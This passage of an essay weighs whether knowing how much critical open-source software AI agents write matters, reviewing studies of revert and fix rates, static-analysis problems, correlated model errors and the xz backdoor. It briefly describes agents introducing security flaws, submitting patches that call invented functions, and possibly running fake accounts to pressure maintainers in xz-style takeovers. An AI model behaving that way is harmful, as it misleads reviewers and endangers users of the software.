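According to premise (5), it is harmful not to know what share of critical software is maintained by humans. Many programmers would disagree, because they judge code by whether it works. Even if the code's origin matters, maintainers may only need to know it for the change they are reviewing, not for critical software as a whole.

### The case that origin is irrelevant

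In June 2025, readers of the Linux news site LWN argued about a kernel patch that Levin had submitted without disclosing that a language model generated it. drago01 wrote that only the correctness of a patch mattered, and that reviews exist to check it. SLi (2025), in *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, agreed and held the person who submits a bad patch responsible for it, whether they used a language model or edited the code in Microsoft Word.

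Open-source code is unusually easy to judge on its merits, because anyone can read it, run its tests and see which bugs users report. The test results don't depend on who wrote the code. A maintainer who rejects a correct fix because an AI agent wrote it leaves the bug in place for everyone who depends on the library.

Human authorship is also a weak guarantee. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for insecure patterns, such as a password written directly into the program. At least one appeared in 4.6% of the pull requests from people and 2.9% of those from five AI agents. Attackers can't necessarily exploit these patterns. The rate also varied a lot among the agents, and Claude Code's was 9.5%, perhaps because its pull requests were much longer.

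Knowing where a change came from can help maintainers decide which changes to read closely. They have to be selective because most have a few hours a week, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. The argument that authorship doesn't matter works best for a reviewer who can check everything, because such a reviewer would learn nothing more from the author's name.

### Where the comparison with the web fails

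A library that reads dates returns the same date whoever wrote it, and most of its users never wanted to hear from its author. The tweets that began "i hate texting" are different because they had value only as reports of how somebody felt. If a program wrote them, nobody felt that way, and they have no point however convincing they are.

Other parts of a software project are more like social posts, in that it matters who wrote them. When a reviewer approves a change, people assume that somebody looked at it. A promise to fix security flaws for five more years is only as reliable as the person or company behind it. If an agent wrote the approval and the promise under a person's name, users would be relying on attention and commitment that don't exist, even if the code were excellent.

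Unlike a social media post, a software library needs continued maintenance to keep up with new operating systems and new attacks. The fact that it works today is weak evidence that anyone will be able to fix it in three years.

### What happens to AI-written code after merging

If AI-written code were much worse than human code, its origin would be a useful warning. Several studies have compared what happens to AI-written and human code after a project accepts it. In their census, Khosravani and Mockus counted how often developers *reverted*, or undid, commits by agents and by people in the same projects. Kraishan counted reverts within 90 days of a pull request's merge.

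Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that corrected earlier ones. They used a language model to confirm each match and checked a sample of its answers by hand. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories until a commit changed or removed them.

| Study | Measure | AI | Human |
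|---|---|---:|---:|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits, Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits, Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits, OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a revert within 90 days, Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a revert within 90 days, Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
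| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |

The revert rates are mostly lower for AI commits, but people may give agents safer tasks. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits were bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of human commits. Developers may be less likely to undo a bug fix than a new feature.

Kraishan's measure is rougher. It checks for any revert message among later commits to the file that the pull request changed most, so in a busy file it could pick up the reversal of someone else's work. Fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from the same repositories as the human ones. Still, Codex and Devin differ from each other more than either differs from people. A company choosing a library might therefore learn more from which agent the library's maintainers use than from the total AI share.

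Within the same repositories, the odds that a pull request needed a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is clear but small in absolute terms, at about 13 extra fixes per thousand pull requests. Xia and Miller found that commits of all kinds changed agents' lines about as often as people's, but bug fixes changed them 51% more often. Agents' code also triggered 1.51 times as many high-severity security warnings per line as people's.

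In the same study, projects that merged more pull requests without review had to change agents' code more often, relative to people's code. This somewhat supports the view that careful review matters more than whether a person or an agent wrote the code, although the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

#### Tracing bugs back to their source

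Khosravani and Mockus report another measure that favours AI. For each bug fix by a person, they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. If agents caused more than their share of bugs, they should have made that previous commit disproportionately often. The researchers divided each agent's share of these previous commits by its share of all the project's commits, and got 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. At a ratio of 0.33, an agent that made 30% of a project's commits would have made the commit before only about 10% of the human bug fixes.

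They call this their weakest evidence because their archive was missing 15% to 46% of the later commits, so the previous commit on record was often not the actual previous commit. The measure also leaves out bugs that agents fixed. That omission could be large, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent.

Results for the same code can also change with the method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on 215 other repositories. When they identified bug fixes mainly by keywords in commit messages, agents' code needed 32% fewer fixes than people's, but when they used language models to read the messages, it needed 37% more. Neither difference was statistically significant. After they corrected for the models' errors, bug fixes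 made up about 24% of the later changes to both agents' and people's code.

#### Debt Behind the AI Boom

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) measured problems in the code itself. They collected 302,579 commits with marks from five AI tools and checked the files before and after each commit with *static analysis*, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it.

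They found that 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Most of the problems (89.3%) were *code smells*, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it. When they checked the latest version of each repository, 22.7% of the problems were still there. In one of the more serious cases, Devin used a variable that didn't exist in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

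The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Human commits might do the same, because new code tends to bring new problems whoever writes it. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the two because they doubted they could find a set of human commits free of unmarked AI work, so we can't tell whether 9.1% is high or low.

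#### What studies of marked work can miss

Liu and colleagues studied only marked AI work, as did Khosravani and Mockus, and unmarked work may be better or worse. People who leave the mark on may also test more carefully, or may work on projects that check AI code more closely. But people may omit the mark when they have rewritten most of what the model gave them.

Unmarked AI work also distorts the comparisons, because researchers count it as human. Suppose 2% of human changes and 3% of AI changes need a fix, so the AI rate is 50% higher. If AI wrote a third of the changes counted as human, and 3% of those also need a fix, the measured human rate rises to 2.3% and the AI rate looks only 29% higher. If 5% of the unmarked AI changes need a fix, the measured human rate rises to 3% and the difference disappears.

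Mao and colleagues found mostly small differences, and they largely avoided this problem by using older human-written code. None of these studies gives users much reason to avoid a library just because AI wrote part of it. But much of the data comes from the first half of 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't expect

Even if AI makes no more mistakes than people, it may make different ones. In *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, excors (2025) argued that reviewers learn from experience which errors well-meaning people make and look for those. A person is unlikely to invent a set of functions and then submit a neat, well-documented patch that calls them, but a model might. A reviewer who doesn't know that a model wrote the patch may not think to check whether the functions exist.

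Tools can catch many mistakes of this kind. Of the errors that Liu and colleagues classed as affecting correctness, 82% were references to something undefined, which an automatic check can find in seconds. But they counted only problems that such checks detect, so their study provides no evidence about subtler errors, such as a patch that handles every tested case correctly but is based on a misunderstanding of what the program is for.

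In the LWN thread, drago01 replied that the submitter should already have reviewed the model's work. If maintainers don't trust the submitter to do that, they have a problem whether or not a model was involved. Levin's patch is a difficult case for this reply, because he was one of the kernel's most trusted developers and an error still got through. With a note on the patch disclosing the model's use, the other reviewers would at least have known to look for unfamiliar mistakes, even without an estimate of how much AI work the kernel contains.

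### The xz backdoor

excors gave the example of Jia Tan to show that the source of a patch matters. In 2021, someone using that name began contributing useful patches to xz, a free tool and library for compressing files. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer too.

In early 2024, Jia Tan published two releases of xz that contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads xz's library, so the backdoor could have let an attacker take control of those machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

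Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. The problem of not knowing who is behind a contribution therefore existed before AI agents were common. xz would have counted as human-maintained by almost any measure. Jia Tan could probably have passed a comprehension audit, since whoever hid the backdoor understood the code very well.

The case also weakens the argument that the submitter is responsible. Holding submitters responsible helps only if someone can find them, and Jia Tan disappeared. Better records of the release process might have helped more, because part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public repository.

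Agents could make this kind of attack take far less effort. Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of one project, but an attacker with agents could try the same thing on hundreds of projects at once. The agents could also run fake accounts to pressure the maintainers. A maintainer facing such a campaign needs to know who is asking for authority over the project, and knowing AI's overall share of the work on critical software wouldn't help with that.

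### Errors that many projects share

The total share matters more if AI causes many projects to fail in the same way. Suppose each of 1,000 libraries has a 1% chance of containing a certain flaw. If people wrote them independently, about ten would have it, and rarely more than 20. If one model wrote them all and always solved the problem the same way, there would be a 99% chance that none had the flaw and a 1% chance that all did. The expected number is ten in both cases, so a comparison of average quality would not show the difference.

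Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrong in one set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if different companies had built them. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that three models given identical requests for small automation tools produced largely the same security flaws. Only three flaws were unique to one model. Identical requests make this overlap more likely, though, and programmers seldom ask for exactly the same thing.

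Having a second model review the code may not solve the problem. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of models that wrote and reviewed code together reduced security flaws by up to 50% overall. But some types of flaw became more common with each round, and several of these types were the same across models. Once the reviewing models had judged the code ready to use, they kept missing flaws that the writing model reintroduced.

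There is disagreement about how alike AI-written programs are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) argues in its subtitle that AI "Homogenizes Syntax, Not (Necessarily) Semantics". Two programs can look alike but behave differently, in which case they may not share a flaw.

People also create shared flaws when they use the same library. A bug in a popular library affects every program that loads it, so those programs share the flaw more directly than programs written by the same model do. But the library's maintainers can fix the bug once and publish a new version for everyone. If a model has written the same mistake into 1,000 separate projects, each project has to find and fix its own copy.

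To estimate this risk, researchers would need to know how much critical software comes from each model, or from models with similar weaknesses. Most marked AI commits come from Claude Code, which suggests a high concentration, but nobody knows whether the same is true of unmarked work. Researchers could also search critical projects for known flaws without knowing who wrote the code, but this would miss any weakness that nobody had discovered.

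### Tracing a model's work

Sometimes a project needs to find everything that came from one source. After researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the kernel's developers banned the whole university in 2021. They also re-examined its earlier patches, which they could find by searching for the university's email addresses.

A project might have to do the same for a model that turned out to introduce a certain security flaw. This possibility was one of the kernel's original reasons for asking contributors to name their models. Even if only some of the model's commits were marked, developers could study those to learn what the mistake looks like, then search the rest of the code for it. For this purpose, Khosravani and Mockus recommend a standard line in AI-assisted commits, similar to the kernel's "Signed-off-by".

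Incomplete marks are less useful for copyright. If a court decided that a project couldn't use a model's output, the decision would presumably also cover unmarked lines, which might have no recognisable pattern. But anyone suing the project would have the same trouble proving which lines came from the model. Someone who claimed that a model had copied their program could instead point to similar passages in the project's code, which could infringe their copyright whether a person or a model had copied them.

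### Losing access to the models

In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher worries that some software will become impossible to maintain without AI. Programmers used to buy a compiler once, but a project that relies on agents has to keep paying for them. It could lose access if prices rise or a government restricts trade in the most powerful models. By then, its developers may no longer be able to understand the code on their own.

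If a project lost access to the AI model that maintains its code, the software would still work, and the trouble would begin when it needed a change. A small, finished library might go years without one, while a web browser could need an urgent security fix within days. The project could also switch to another company's model, or keep a copy of one that anyone can download.

People can take over code that agents wrote, and so far they often do. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code, but that code came from pull requests opened by July 2025. Xia and Miller followed projects with sustained agent use until May 2026 and found that agents' commits accounted for nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. Agents may be taking on more of this work, or they may do more of it in projects that already use them heavily.

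People would find it hard to go back to maintaining a project like Bun themselves, since agents have written most of its code and its creator didn't read all of it. New maintainers could start with the parts that needed fixing, but they would work much more slowly than the agents had.

Premise (5) is most convincing here, because many projects could lose access to their agents at the same time. Developers from other projects might help if one library lost its agents, but if thousands of critical libraries lost theirs in the same week, too few people might understand the code. A government or foundation could prepare for this only if it knew roughly how many projects were at risk.

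The AI share of commits would be a poor guide to how many critical projects have maintainers who understand the code. A project whose agents write 90% of its commits may have maintainers who understand every change, while another with a 20% share may have nobody who understands the part the agents wrote. A better test would be to ask the maintainers of a random sample of critical projects to fix a recent bug without AI, and count how many succeed.
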